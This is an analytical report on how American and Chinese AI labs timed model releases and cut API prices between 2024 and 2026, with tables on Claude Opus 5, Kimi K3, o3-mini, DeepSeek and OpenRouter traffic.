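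Signs of a new Anthropic model had appeared before K3's release. On July 8 a developer found an entry called "Claude Honeycomb EAP" in the list of models offered by Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The entry described an Anthropic research model in early access, with a million-token context window, "extra high effort" and "safety fallbacks". It disappeared within hours. Valletta Software's *Claude Opus 5 Next Week?* (2026) collected this sighting and a dozen other rumors, and was last updated on July 15, the day before K3 came out.

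| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 28 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.8 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| June 30 | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5 |
| July 8 | Honeycomb appears briefly in Cursor |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 |
| July 16 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| July 24 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 |

Honeycomb was probably Opus 5, though Anthropic did not confirm it. As in the listing, the released model has an "xhigh" effort setting and falls back to Opus 4.8 when its safety filters block a request. The match is not conclusive, because Fable 5 already used the same kind of fallback. Valletta Software also points out that some early-access models in Cursor never reach the public.

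Before K3 came out, people already expected Opus 5 soon. *神秘Opus 5意外曝光！达里奥紧急开会* (2026), published on July 12 by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported speculation that the model would arrive at the end of the month. Valletta Software traced that guess to one developer's reading of the Cursor listing. Other rumors ranged from the following week to early August. With so many guesses, some were bound to be close, so they are useful mainly as evidence that a release was expected.

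Anthropic's frequent releases also make the timing less remarkable. The four Anthropic releases in the table came 12, 21 and 24 days apart, a span of 57 days. On 24 of those days, an Anthropic release was at most eight days away, so a Chinese model released on a random date in that period would have had a 42 percent chance of seeming to provoke one. The interval before Opus 5 was the longest of the three, so there is no visible sign that Anthropic had sped up.

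### What Anthropic could have changed in eight days

Anthropic cannot have trained and tested Opus 5 in response to K3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report that accompanied the model, describes tests that ran throughout the later stages of training, including about 3,200 sessions in which another AI model probed Opus 5 for bad behavior and an automated review of about 1.5 million training episodes. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model. Staff and outside customers tried early versions before release, but Anthropic does not give the dates.

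Anthropic could still have brought the final launch date forward by shortening the last stage. For earlier models, the company had published results from a live bug bounty, in which outsiders earn rewards for tricking the model into following hidden malicious instructions. According to the Anthropic report, the bounty for Opus 5 was "still being set up" at release, which is compatible with some haste. But this is weak evidence, because the company reported several other tests of the same weakness and may have been changing its procedure. Even if Anthropic did hurry, the unfinished bounty does not show which competitor it was responding to.

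Anthropic had good reasons to hurry that had nothing to do with K3. *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026) describes businesses complaining that Fable 5 used too many tokens and ran up large bills. Opus 5 came close to Fable 5's performance at half the price. OpenAI had also stressed economy when it released GPT-5.6 on July 9. On July 12 Anthropic extended subscribers' access to Fable 5 by a week. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) attributed the extension to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic was therefore already changing its plans under pressure from an American rival four days before K3.

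Chinese competition was also part of the background. 李's *中国模型加速AI明星“内卷”，Anthropic上新Claude Opus 5，性能逼近Fable 5，价格打对折* presents Opus 5 as a response to a market in which Chinese labs kept offering cheaper models and companies were reconsidering their spending on AI. This may well explain why Anthropic wanted an economical model near the top of its range. But the claim concerns months of pressure from many models, so it does not help explain why Anthropic launched Opus 5 on July 24 instead of July 31.

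No executive is known to have made a statement about Opus 5 like the one Altman made after R1. Without a promised date or testimony from inside the company, the public evidence can't establish how many days, if any, the release was brought forward. If Anthropic had intended to launch on July 31, as the most common rumor implied, the model came out seven days early. If the intended date was August 7, it came out fourteen days early. Both figures rest on guesses by outsiders, and even if one is correct, GPT-5.6 could account for the whole change.

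### Do American labs keep finished models in reserve?

Opus 5 went straight to the top of Artificial Analysis's index, overtaking K3. Google also released new models soon after K3, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Taboga reports that some commentators suspect American labs of holding back trained models to release when a competitor advances. He finds the sequence of releases consistent with this strategy but writes that "no public evidence confirms it".

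Labs certainly have models that the public cannot use, which gives a reasonable basis for suspecting that they hold some in reserve. Anthropic discloses in its training summary that models not available on the market generated some of the data used to train Opus 5. But an unreleased model may be experimental, unfinished, or too expensive to offer widely. It is a reserve in the commentators' sense only if it is ready for customers and the lab is holding it back until a rival moves.

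The known dates limit how long Anthropic could have held Opus 5 in this way. According to the system card, the model's knowledge runs to May 2026, which is 54 to 84 days before its release, depending on whether that means the end or the start of the month. Further training and testing had to fit into that time. Anthropic states in the training summary that it collected some of the training data as late as July. If Opus 5 used July data, Anthropic finished it at most 23 days before release. The wording may be a standard phrase, though, so the 23-day figure is less certain.

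Holding the model back for a well-timed announcement would also have meant several weeks of lost sales and frustrated customers. Anthropic had been limiting access to Fable 5 because it was short of computing power, and customers were unhappy with their bills. A finished model with similar abilities at half the price would have eased both problems, if the lower price reflected a lower running cost.

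The history of o3 also fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI held a finished model in reserve. OpenAI took 117 days after announcing o3 to release the full model, even though R1 appeared in that time and Altman promised to bring releases forward. Either OpenAI could not release it sooner at an acceptable cost or it chose not to. Strong test results evidently do not mean that a company has a product it can release on demand.

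A more modest version of the theory, which requires no secret stockpile, is easier to believe. A lab that releases a model every few weeks usually has another one close to completion, and it can bring the launch forward by a few days when a rival attracts attention. This would make releases like Opus 5 look like quick responses, but the lab could gain no more than the time left in final testing and launch preparations.

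### The documents that would settle the question

For o3-mini, the most valuable document would be OpenAI's internal launch calendar from January 19, 2025, the day before R1 was released. If the calendar already listed January 31, the day o3-mini came out, then OpenAI did not bring the release forward, unless staff privately expected a delay. A listed date of February 5 would imply that OpenAI moved the release up by five days. Messages between managers from January 20 to 28 could then show whether they changed the date because of DeepSeek, and the same records might identify the other releases Altman had in mind.

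For Opus 5, the equivalent is Anthropic's calendar on July 15, 2026, together with an earlier version from July 8. If the release date changed between July 8 and 15, that would point to GPT-5.6, while a change after July 16 would make K3 the likelier cause. Outside parties may also have records of the planned date, because cloud companies need notice before they can offer a new model and customers who supply quotations for an announcement usually learn when it is due. A draft of the European training summary from before July 16 would be especially helpful if it gave the date Opus 5 was expected to go on the market.

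To test the reserve theory, investigators would need the dates when Anthropic finished the final version of Opus 5 and when its safety reviewers approved it, along with any instruction to wait. A long gap between approval and release would not prove the theory, since a chip shortage could cause the same delay. The decisive evidence would be a written plan, made before K3, to hold an approved model until a competitor released something better.

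## Price cuts in 2024 and 2025 and the trend behind them

AI prices were already falling fast when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so some American price cuts would have followed even if nobody had reacted to it. Most of the main American prices stayed the same in the months after R1, and two of the cuts that people credit to it date from 2024, so the popular story that R1 set off an American price war is mostly wrong.

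### How fast prices were falling

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed price measurements in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They collected prices from OpenRouter from July 2023 to December 2025, matched them to Artificial Analysis's benchmark index, and recorded the lowest input price on the market for each level of ability. The price of a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years, or an average of 25 percent a month.

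Other measures show a slower decline. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an article from the Toulouse School of Economics, reports that prices for GPT-4-class models fell by around 90 percent in 16 months. OpenAI cut its prices per token by nearly 90 percent between March 2023 and November 2024, according to *Prices Tumble*, a review of the 2024 price cuts. The thousandfold figure is larger partly because it tracks the cheapest model from any company. It probably overstates the saving for many customers, since a small new model can match GPT-4 on benchmarks but still be worse at some other tasks.

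Most of this decline came from new models, because labs rarely cut the price of an existing closed one. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a closed model changed in only 1.8 percent of weeks, compared with 5.5 percent for open-weight models. A new closed model also tends to launch at its predecessor's price, so customers get a more capable model for the same money. Many chose the extra capability over paying less. The average price that OpenRouter customers paid for output fluctuated between about $2 and $4 per million tokens throughout 2025, with no lasting fall.

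A price cut to an existing closed model is therefore unusual enough to need an explanation. At a rate of 1.8 percent a week, a given model has a 3.6 percent chance of a price change in any two weeks. Among 15 closed models, the chance of at least one change in that time is 42 percent, if the changes are independent. A price change soon after a Chinese release is therefore much easier to find by looking across all the models than by checking one chosen beforehand.

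The input price of an open-weight model is about 13.5 percent of that of a comparable closed model, though open-weight models are usually described as about 90 percent cheaper. The estimate comes from a regression that controls for a model's scores, age, developer and how much text it can take in. In that regression, the natural logarithm of the input price is 2.0 lower for open-weight models, and e^−2 is about 0.135.

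Prices fell for three main reasons:

- **Better algorithms.** Labs learned to get the same results with less computation. R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at a time, as Taboga notes.
- **Better hardware.** Startups such as Groq and SambaNova designed chips specifically for running models, and used them to offer open-weight models faster and more cheaply.
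- **Thinner margins.** The companies that host open-weight models compete on price and have no development costs to recover. Soon after Meta released Llama 3 70B in April 2024, hosts offered it at an average of $0.78 for input and $0.95 for output. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had launched a few months earlier at $10 and $30.

Better algorithms and hardware lower prices in both countries, but thinner margins come from companies competing with one another. The trend therefore already includes some reactions, probably some of them to Chinese models, and an analyst who subtracts the whole trend from a price cut will remove a few real reactions too.

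### The Chinese price war of May 2024

The clearest price reactions of this period took place within China. DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024 and soon charged $0.14 per million tokens for input and $0.28 for output. Yicai Global's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* dates the start of the cuts to May 6 and lists DeepSeek and Zhipu among the first companies to make them.

On May 15, ByteDance priced its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan ($0.11) per million tokens. Six days later, Alibaba cut the price of Qwen-Long, a model for long documents, from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan. Baidu responded within four hours by making its ERNIE Speed and ERNIE Lite models free, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Tencent and the speech technology company iFlytek then made their light models free.

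Baidu may well have prepared its May 2024 offer in advance, but its timing is very hard to explain without Alibaba's announcement. A common fall in costs cannot explain this sequence, because no company's computing costs fell to zero in an afternoon. The Chinese price cuts of 2023, by contrast, followed gains in efficiency, according to KrASIA, including a 99 percent reduction in the cost of running Baidu's main model.

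Alibaba's cut is also consistent with a response to ByteDance. Alibaba lowered the price of Qwen-Long to just below Doubao's, but cut the price of Qwen-Max, its more advanced model, by a smaller 67 percent. Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted in Disruption Banking, thought the move was "probably in response to ByteDance's recently launched Doubao LLMs". Liu Weiguang, who ran Alibaba's public cloud business, gave reporters a different reason, saying that the company wanted to speed up the use of AI in China (China Daily (2024)). Both explanations can be true, because a company that wants more customers has to consider its competitors' prices.

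DeepSeek cut its prices first, but it is less certain that ByteDance was reacting to it. ByteDance might have set low prices anyway, because it was launching a range of models for business customers and newcomers often start with low prices. Deep discounts are also common in China, where Alibaba, Tencent and the retailer JD were already in a separate price war over cloud computing, as Fortune (2024) reported.

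Rivals also could not undercut Baidu's offer. Tencent and iFlytek matched it with their smallest models but kept charging for their better ones.

### Two American cuts with the wrong date

Silicon Canals, a technology news site, gives a typical account of what happened after R1. It reports that OpenAI "slashed prices on its GPT-4o mini model" and that Google responded by making Gemini 1.5 Flash much more affordable. Both are small, cheap models, so the story sounds plausible. But the low prices came first:

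| Model | Low price (input / output) | Date it took effect | Days before R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 / $0.60 | July 18, 2024 | 186 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.075 / $0.30 | August 12, 2024 | 161 |

GPT-4o mini's price was low from launch, as OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* (2024) shows. Google cut the price of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 78 percent for input and 71 percent for output, which Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced on August 8 in *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more*. *Prices Tumble* includes both prices in its review of 2024.

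There was no second round of cuts soon after R1 that would support the claim. GPT-4o mini still cost $0.15 and $0.60 on February 5, 2025, when Willison (2025) compared it with Google's new models in *Gemini 2.0 is now available to everyone*. Gemini 1.5 Flash was still at its August price later that month. Silicon Canals may also have misdated the Chinese cuts, since the ones it lists, by Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, with some models made free, closely resemble those of May 2024.

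OpenAI's own comparisons suggest that it had American rivals in mind when it launched GPT-4o mini, though the dates also allow for a response to DeepSeek V2. GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens, and DeepSeek V2 had cost $0.14 two months earlier. OpenAI presented GPT-4o mini as more than 60 percent cheaper than its older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and compared its test scores with those of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Three weeks later, Google cut Gemini 1.5 Flash to half the price of GPT-4o mini. Willison (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop*, called the price war over small models "red hot", and the most important offers on his list all came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

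Google also cut the price of its larger Gemini 1.5 Pro by more than half in September 2024. By the time R1 came out, American labs had been undercutting one another for months.

### What happened to American prices after R1

In its release note for R1, DeepSeek (2025) set the price per million tokens at $0.55 for input and $2.19 for output, with input that its servers had recently processed priced at $0.14. OpenAI was charging $15 and $60 for o1, the model to which DeepSeek compared R1. If R1 had forced a general price war, the prices of the main American models should have fallen after its release.

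| Product | Price when R1 came out | Later price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | $15 / $60 | $15 / $60 (January 31, 2025) |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10 | $2.50 / $10 (June 10) |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet | $3 / $15 (version 3.5) | $3 / $15 (version 4, June 10) |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.075 / $0.30 | $0.075 / $0.30 (February 25) |
| OpenAI's small reasoning model | $3 / $12 (o1-mini) | $1.10 / $4.40 (o3-mini, January 31) |
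| OpenAI o3 | Not yet released | $10 / $40 at launch in April; $2 / $8 from June 10 |

Only OpenAI's newer reasoning models became much cheaper. OpenAI left o1 at 27 times the price of DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet at the same price through several versions, even though R1's input price was less than a fifth of Sonnet's.

DeepSeek raised the price of its general-purpose V3 model in the same period. A 45-day promotion had begun on December 26, 2024, and when it ended, the output price rose from 2 yuan to 8 yuan ($1.09) per million tokens and the standard input price doubled, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek-V3 ends promotional pricing, updates API service rates* (2025). V3 was still cheap, but the January price that American labs competed with was a temporary discount.

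### o3-mini against o1-mini

OpenAI's o3-mini is the best candidate for a price reaction to R1. OpenAI released it eleven days after R1, at 63 percent below the price of o1-mini, its previous small reasoning model (*Reasoning in High Gear*). R1 probably had little effect on the exact launch date, but a company can set a price much later than it sets a schedule. The two products were also similar, since both offered developers cheap reasoning.

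OpenAI seems to have once expected to charge more for o3-mini. *Live blog* (Willison, 2024) records that OpenAI previewed the model on December 20, 2024 with a chart that used o1-mini to estimate its cost. OpenAI's launch announcement (2025) also described o3-mini as "maintaining the low cost" of o1-mini, even though its price was 63 percent lower.

The wording makes more sense if OpenAI also cut the price of o1-mini. OpenAI's *o1-mini* page in its developer documentation later listed the older model at the same $1.10 and $4.40. OpenAI may have planned to sell both models at $3 and $12, then lowered both prices after R1. But the page does not date the change, and the December chart may have used o1-mini only because OpenAI had not yet chosen a price for the newer model.

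The new price was almost exactly double R1's for both input and output. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that OpenAI set the price with R1 in view, because OpenAI already charged four times as much for output as for input on o1-mini, and DeepSeek used nearly the same ratio. With those ratios, doubling R1's input price meant roughly doubling its output price too.

The general trend could account for much of the cut. If prices fall by a factor F over T months, a price that starts at P should be P × F^(−t/T) after t months. OpenAI released o3-mini 141 days, or about 4.6 months, after o1-mini. Starting from o1-mini's input price of $3, the three estimates of the trend give:

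| Estimate of the trend | Expected fall | Expected input price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own prices: 90% in 20 months | 41% | $1.76 |
| GPT-4-class models: 90% in 16 months | 49% | $1.54 |
| Cheapest model at GPT-4's level: 99.9% in 24 months | 74% | $0.79 |
| **Actual price of o3-mini** | **63%** | **$1.10** |

On the slowest trend, R1 could explain at most $0.66 of the $1.90 reduction, while the fastest trend accounts for all of it. These estimates are for a fixed level of ability, but o3-mini was better than o1-mini, so OpenAI's customers gained more than the price alone implies.

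However, a smooth trend poorly predicts what one lab would have charged on a given day, because closed labs usually keep a price steady for a long time and then change it in a single step. If OpenAI had followed the common practice of launching a new model at the old one's price, o3-mini would have cost $3, and the whole $1.90 cut could be a reaction. The estimated size of the reaction therefore depends more on the choice of counterfactual than on the precise rate of the trend.

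Economic theory gives some support to the idea of a reaction. In the model that TSE describes, a cheap open-weight rival attracts customers who place a low value on AI, while those who value it most stay with the premium product. The closed lab's best response is to lower prices for customers in between. OpenAI's changes fit this pattern, since it cut the price of its smaller reasoning model but not of o1.

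o3-mini also competed with reasoning models from Google, which had released a preview of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December, and Alibaba, which had QwQ. No public statement from OpenAI links o3-mini's price to R1 or either of these models. R1 is the most likely influence because it was the newest and had a very low published price for a model at o1's level. It probably made o3-mini somewhat cheaper than it would otherwise have been, but there is too little evidence to say by how much.

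### Google's new prices in February 2025

On February 5, sixteen days after R1's release, Google announced that it would "continue to reduce costs" with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. Input prices fell only for longer prompts, which suggests that the announcement was not another reaction. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google had charged $0.075 per million input tokens in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and twice as much in longer ones. It now charged $0.10 for 2.0 Flash and $0.075 for Flash-Lite, regardless of prompt length.

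For short prompts, then, 2.0 Flash cost a third more than the model it replaced, and Flash-Lite cost the same. Only customers who sent long prompts paid less. Let s be the share of a customer's input tokens that come in short prompts. The old and new Flash models cost the same when

0.075s + 0.15(1 − s) = 0.10,

which gives s = 2/3. A customer saved money by moving to 2.0 Flash only if more than a third of the input came in long prompts. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.0*, were careful on this point and wrote that costs "can be lower" for customers with a mixture of short and long prompts.

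Google described Flash-Lite as better than 1.5 Flash "at the same speed and cost". Closed labs normally improve a model and keep the price. Google had also released 2.0 Flash as a free experimental preview before R1 came out. Its February prices were hardly a cut, so they don't qualify as a price reaction to R1.

### OpenAI's cut to o3 in June 2025

OpenAI made its largest price cut of 2025 on June 10, when it lowered o3 from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. This 80 percent cut came 55 days after the model's release. At the rates in the three trend estimates, the price would have fallen by 19 to 41 percent in that time.

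OpenAI attributed the cut to engineering. *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), a post on its developer forum, announced that the company had improved the software that runs the model: "Same exact model—just cheaper." This is believable, and a large saving would explain how OpenAI could afford the new price, but not why it passed the saving on to customers. With an 80 percent cut, usage has to grow fivefold to keep revenue the same.

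Competition from Google is the most likely reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today* points out that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had been much cheaper than o3 at similar performance. Google had updated that model the week before and published a table comparing it with o3, according to Neowin's *OpenAI slashes o3 price by 80%* (2025). For a customer who sends 2 million tokens in prompts of ordinary length and receives 1 million, the bills were:

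- o3 before the cut: $60.00
- o3 after the cut: $12.00
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: $12.50
- DeepSeek R1: $3.29

OpenAI's new price was just below Google's but still more than three times DeepSeek's. VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces 80% price drop for o3, its most powerful reasoning model* (2025) names DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic among several competitors, and cheap Chinese models may have added to the general pressure. But R1's price was the same in June as in January. OpenAI had known that price for almost three months when it launched o3 in April, and it still charged 18 times as much.

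## The price war of 2026

In the summer of 2026, American labs cut the prices of models they were already selling, which they had rarely done after DeepSeek's R1. Most observers saw the cuts as a response to cheap Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, and to competition among the American labs themselves, according to 虎嗅网's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026). Wall Street called the episode the "Kimi moment". But Moonshot's Kimi K3 was expensive by Chinese standards, and it cost more than GPT-5.6 Luna, the small OpenAI model whose price fell by 80 percent two weeks later. DeepSeek's much cheaper models are a more plausible cause of that cut, though they don't explain why it came in July.

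### How prices changed from April to September

DeepSeek moved first, releasing V4 Pro in late April and almost immediately discounting it by 75 percent. The discount was supposed to end on May 31, but on May 23 DeepSeek made it permanent. The price of a million output tokens fell from $3.48 to $0.87, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model*.

American prices were rising at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per output token as the model before it, as Miami Herald's *Deepseek hits OpenAI, Anthropic where it hurts* points out. A company that bought 100 million output tokens a month would have paid $3,000 for GPT-5.5, $2,500 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $87 for V4 Pro. (The article puts the DeepSeek bill at $348, but that was the cost before the discount.)

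Neither American lab cut prices quickly in response. On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna (largest to smallest), and priced Sol the same as GPT-5.5. Most of the American price changes came in the eight weeks from July 30. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) has a timeline of most of them, and 虎嗅网 adds Google's. Prices in the table are per million input and output tokens.

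| Date | Model | Earlier or planned price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 23 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, output only | $3.48 before the April discount | $0.87 |
| July 16 | Kimi K3 | New model | $3 / $15 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 (Opus 4.8) | $5 / $25 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| July 31 | DeepSeek V4 Flash (new version), output only | $0.28 | $0.28 |
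| August 10 | Claude Sonnet 5 | $3 / $15, planned from September 1 | $2 / $10 |
| August 13 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Twice the new price (previous version) | $0.75 / $3.75 until January 2027 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 until at least November 21 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25 (Opus 5) | $4 / $20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $4 / $20 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $2 / $10 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | $0.10 / $0.50 |

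The Luna cut was unusually early as well as large. Labs often wait months before cutting a model's price, but OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 only three weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*.

DeepSeek released its new V4 Flash the following day. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* describes a model that came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on difficult programming tests and cost 28 cents per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus. DeepSeek had charged the same 28 cents for the previous V4 Flash since April, and it cannot have improved the model overnight, so the release was not the instant reply to OpenAI that it appeared to be.

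Claude Opus 5 was also only loosely part of the price war. Anthropic advertised it as half the price of Fable 5, its most capable model. But Opus 5 cost the same as Opus 4.8, so Anthropic had followed the usual practice of offering a better model at the old price.

### What K3 cost to buy and to run

Moonshot raised its prices with K3, charging 100 yuan (about $15) per million output tokens, up from 27 yuan for its predecessor, K2.6. K3 cost at least two and a half times as much as Luna, which was priced at $1 for input and $6 for output even before OpenAI's cut. Customers who wanted something cheaper than Luna therefore had no reason to choose K3.

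K3 was expensive partly because it is a very large model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. Zhou (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports a test by Openzeka, a company that distributes Nvidia's chips. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips could process about 4.05 million input tokens and write 4.05 million output tokens in an hour. At a rental price of $8.99 per chip per hour, a million tokens of each would cost

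8 × $8.99 / 4.05 ≈ $17.76.

Moonshot charged $18 for the same amount. A company that rented chips at that rate to run K3 would have almost nothing left after paying for them. Moonshot's own costs are probably lower, because large buyers pay less for computing and because its servers can often reuse earlier work, which the company said they could do for more than 90 percent of input in programming tasks. Still, Moonshot was in no position to start a price war with K3. Taboga recounts that within days of the release, the company had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them.

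K3 is a much better match for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-range model. Anthropic had launched Sonnet 5 on June 30 at $2 and $10, and planned to raise the price on September 1 to $3 and $15, the same as Moonshot charged for K3. But K3 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, a higher-tier Anthropic model. On August 10 Anthropic cancelled the increase.

The Sonnet case is valuable because Anthropic told customers the planned price 16 days before K3 came out, so the size of the change is known. It was $1 for input and $5 for output, or a third of the planned price. The low launch price itself cannot have been a reaction to K3.

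Anthropic's reason for changing its mind is less clear. According to 虎嗅网, the company wanted businesses that build on Sonnet 5 to have predictable costs, but a fixed price of $3 would also have achieved that. In the six weeks between the two announcements, K3 had come out and OpenAI had cut Terra to $2 and $12, close to Sonnet's launch price. Either could have made the increase seem unwise.

### DeepSeek and the Luna cut

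DeepSeek's V4 Flash and OpenAI's Luna are both cheap models for large volumes of routine work. V4 Flash had cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output since April. Luna launched at seven times that input price and 21 times that output price. After OpenAI cut Luna's price, it cost 1.4 times as much as V4 Flash for input and 4.3 times as much for output.

OpenAI evidently had DeepSeek in mind. With the announcement, it published a chart of models' quality against their cost per task that included DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Woolf points out that Luna, at its old price, would have lost to V4 Pro on that chart. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o mini in 2024, by contrast, it compared the model with ones from Anthropic and Google.

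The new price is also consistent with competition from Google. Willison (2026), in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, observed that Luna now cost less than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google charged $0.25 for input and $1.50 for output, so Luna was exactly 20 percent cheaper on both. Luna's price was closer to Google's than to DeepSeek's, and OpenAI had priced o3 just below a Google model a year earlier.

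DeepSeek's prices also can't explain why OpenAI made the cut on July 30. OpenAI had already known V4 Flash's price for two months when it announced Luna at $1 and $6 in late June, so something else must have changed before the cut. K3 had drawn attention to Chinese models in general, and its weights had been available for three days. VentureBeat's *AI price wars* noted that Opus 5 and two cheap Google models had come out only days earlier. OpenAI also had its first sales figures for Luna, which may have been disappointing.

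OpenAI was considering lower prices before K3 came out. On July 15, a day before the release, Chang (2026) reported in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* that Altman had hinted at cuts in a post about Anthropic's prices. K3 may have affected the size or timing of OpenAI's cuts, but DeepSeek and Google are more convincing reasons for its choice of Luna.

### How DeepSeek sets its prices

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the company sets API prices to recover the cost of its equipment within ten months. Zhou explains what this implies. If a server costs C and earns it back in ten months, it brings in C/10 a month. Over a useful life of about five years, or 60 months, it brings in 6C. If the server is the only cost, the gross margin is

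(6C − C) / 6C ≈ 83 percent.

The technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek's margin on API sales was 82.9 percent for the first seven months of 2026. That almost matches the rule, but it is far above Bianews's estimate of 45 percent. Both the rule and the margin exclude the cost of developing models. Liang also had a reason to stress quick returns, since he was speaking to investors.

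If the rule is accurate, DeepSeek's prices depend mainly on how many paid tokens each server can handle, and much less on rivals' prices. A server that handles twice as many paid tokens can recover its cost at half the price. To cut prices by 75 percent and still recover its server costs on schedule, DeepSeek would have needed four times as many paid tokens from each server. Part of that increase could have come from better software, and some from the discount itself, which could have attracted customers to servers that would otherwise have stood idle.

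V4 Pro's first price may also have been higher than the rule required. DeepSeek had warned that the price would stay high until Huawei could deliver its Ascend 950 chips in large numbers in the second half of the year. The permanent cut came earlier, in May, and DeepSeek did not disclose whether it cut the price because the supply of those chips had improved, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*.

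Xiaomi also cut the price of its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99 percent in May, and Tencent's cloud business halved its price for a MiniMax model in June. In Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), an unnamed industry insider said that DeepSeek's price was approaching the cost of the electricity needed to produce the tokens. That cannot be right if DeepSeek's margin is anywhere near 83 percent. Its low prices appear to be profitable, so American labs could not expect DeepSeek to run out of money and have to raise them.

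### Customers looked for something cheaper

American labs were partly responsible for their customers' sudden interest in prices. OpenAI and Anthropic had moved some companies from fixed subscriptions to usage-based pricing, and bills went up. 观察者网's *中国AI把价格打下来，美国巨头一口气降80%* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*, describes firms that limited their employees' use of AI or tested alternatives. Uber used up its 2026 token budget in the first four months of the year.

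Two large American companies, DoorDash and Airbnb, said they had begun using Chinese models to control costs. Lindy, an AI startup, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. CNBC reported the switch on July 7, nine days before K3 came out.

OpenRouter's traffic gives a broader picture. Taboga estimated how much of it went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, in trillions of tokens a week:

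| Week beginning | All models | Four US labs' closed models | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs lost almost no share in the year after R1, then lost 39 percentage points in six months, even though their traffic almost tripled in those six months. Their traffic grew nearly fortyfold over the whole period. They lost share because the market grew even faster, which is a milder problem than losing existing business.

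The shift to Chinese models began before DeepSeek V4 and well before K3, so no single release can account for it. Chinese models had 4.5 percent of business traffic on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025 and at least 30 percent in every week from February 8, 2026, according to CNBC figures cited by Lena Park on the news site Forkast. By mid-July, they handled 58 percent of the tokens that American firms sent through OpenRouter, according to Fortune (2026). American labs faced months of growing pressure from several Chinese companies.

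But OpenRouter's figures exaggerate the threat. Its customers can change models by editing a line of code, and many joined because they wanted to compare prices. Companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic do not appear in the figures. Tokens also differ greatly in value. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese, but Liu reports that Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 categories of work.

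OpenRouter is also small. Even at $2 per million tokens, 58 trillion tokens a week would come to about $6 billion a year, while Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualized revenue of $105 billion. OpenRouter earned about $140 million a year, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. OpenRouter's figures are best read as an early sign of what price-sensitive developers prefer.

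### What customers actually paid

Silicon Data, a firm that tracks the AI market, found that the price customers paid for the leading American labs' models fell by nearly a quarter between mid-July and mid-August. Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that the firm's index for the whole market fell further, from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to less than $1 in October. Forkast reports that the index was already at $0.97 on September 1.

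An index like this can fall even if no lab changes a price. Suppose a company buys all its tokens at $2 per million, then moves half of them to a model that costs $0.20. Its average price falls 45 percent, to $1.10. Phillips' sources mention both this kind of switching and the growing use of cached input, which is text that a lab's servers have already processed and that the lab charges much less to process again. AI agents use a lot of cached input because they send the earlier steps of a task back to the model with each new step.

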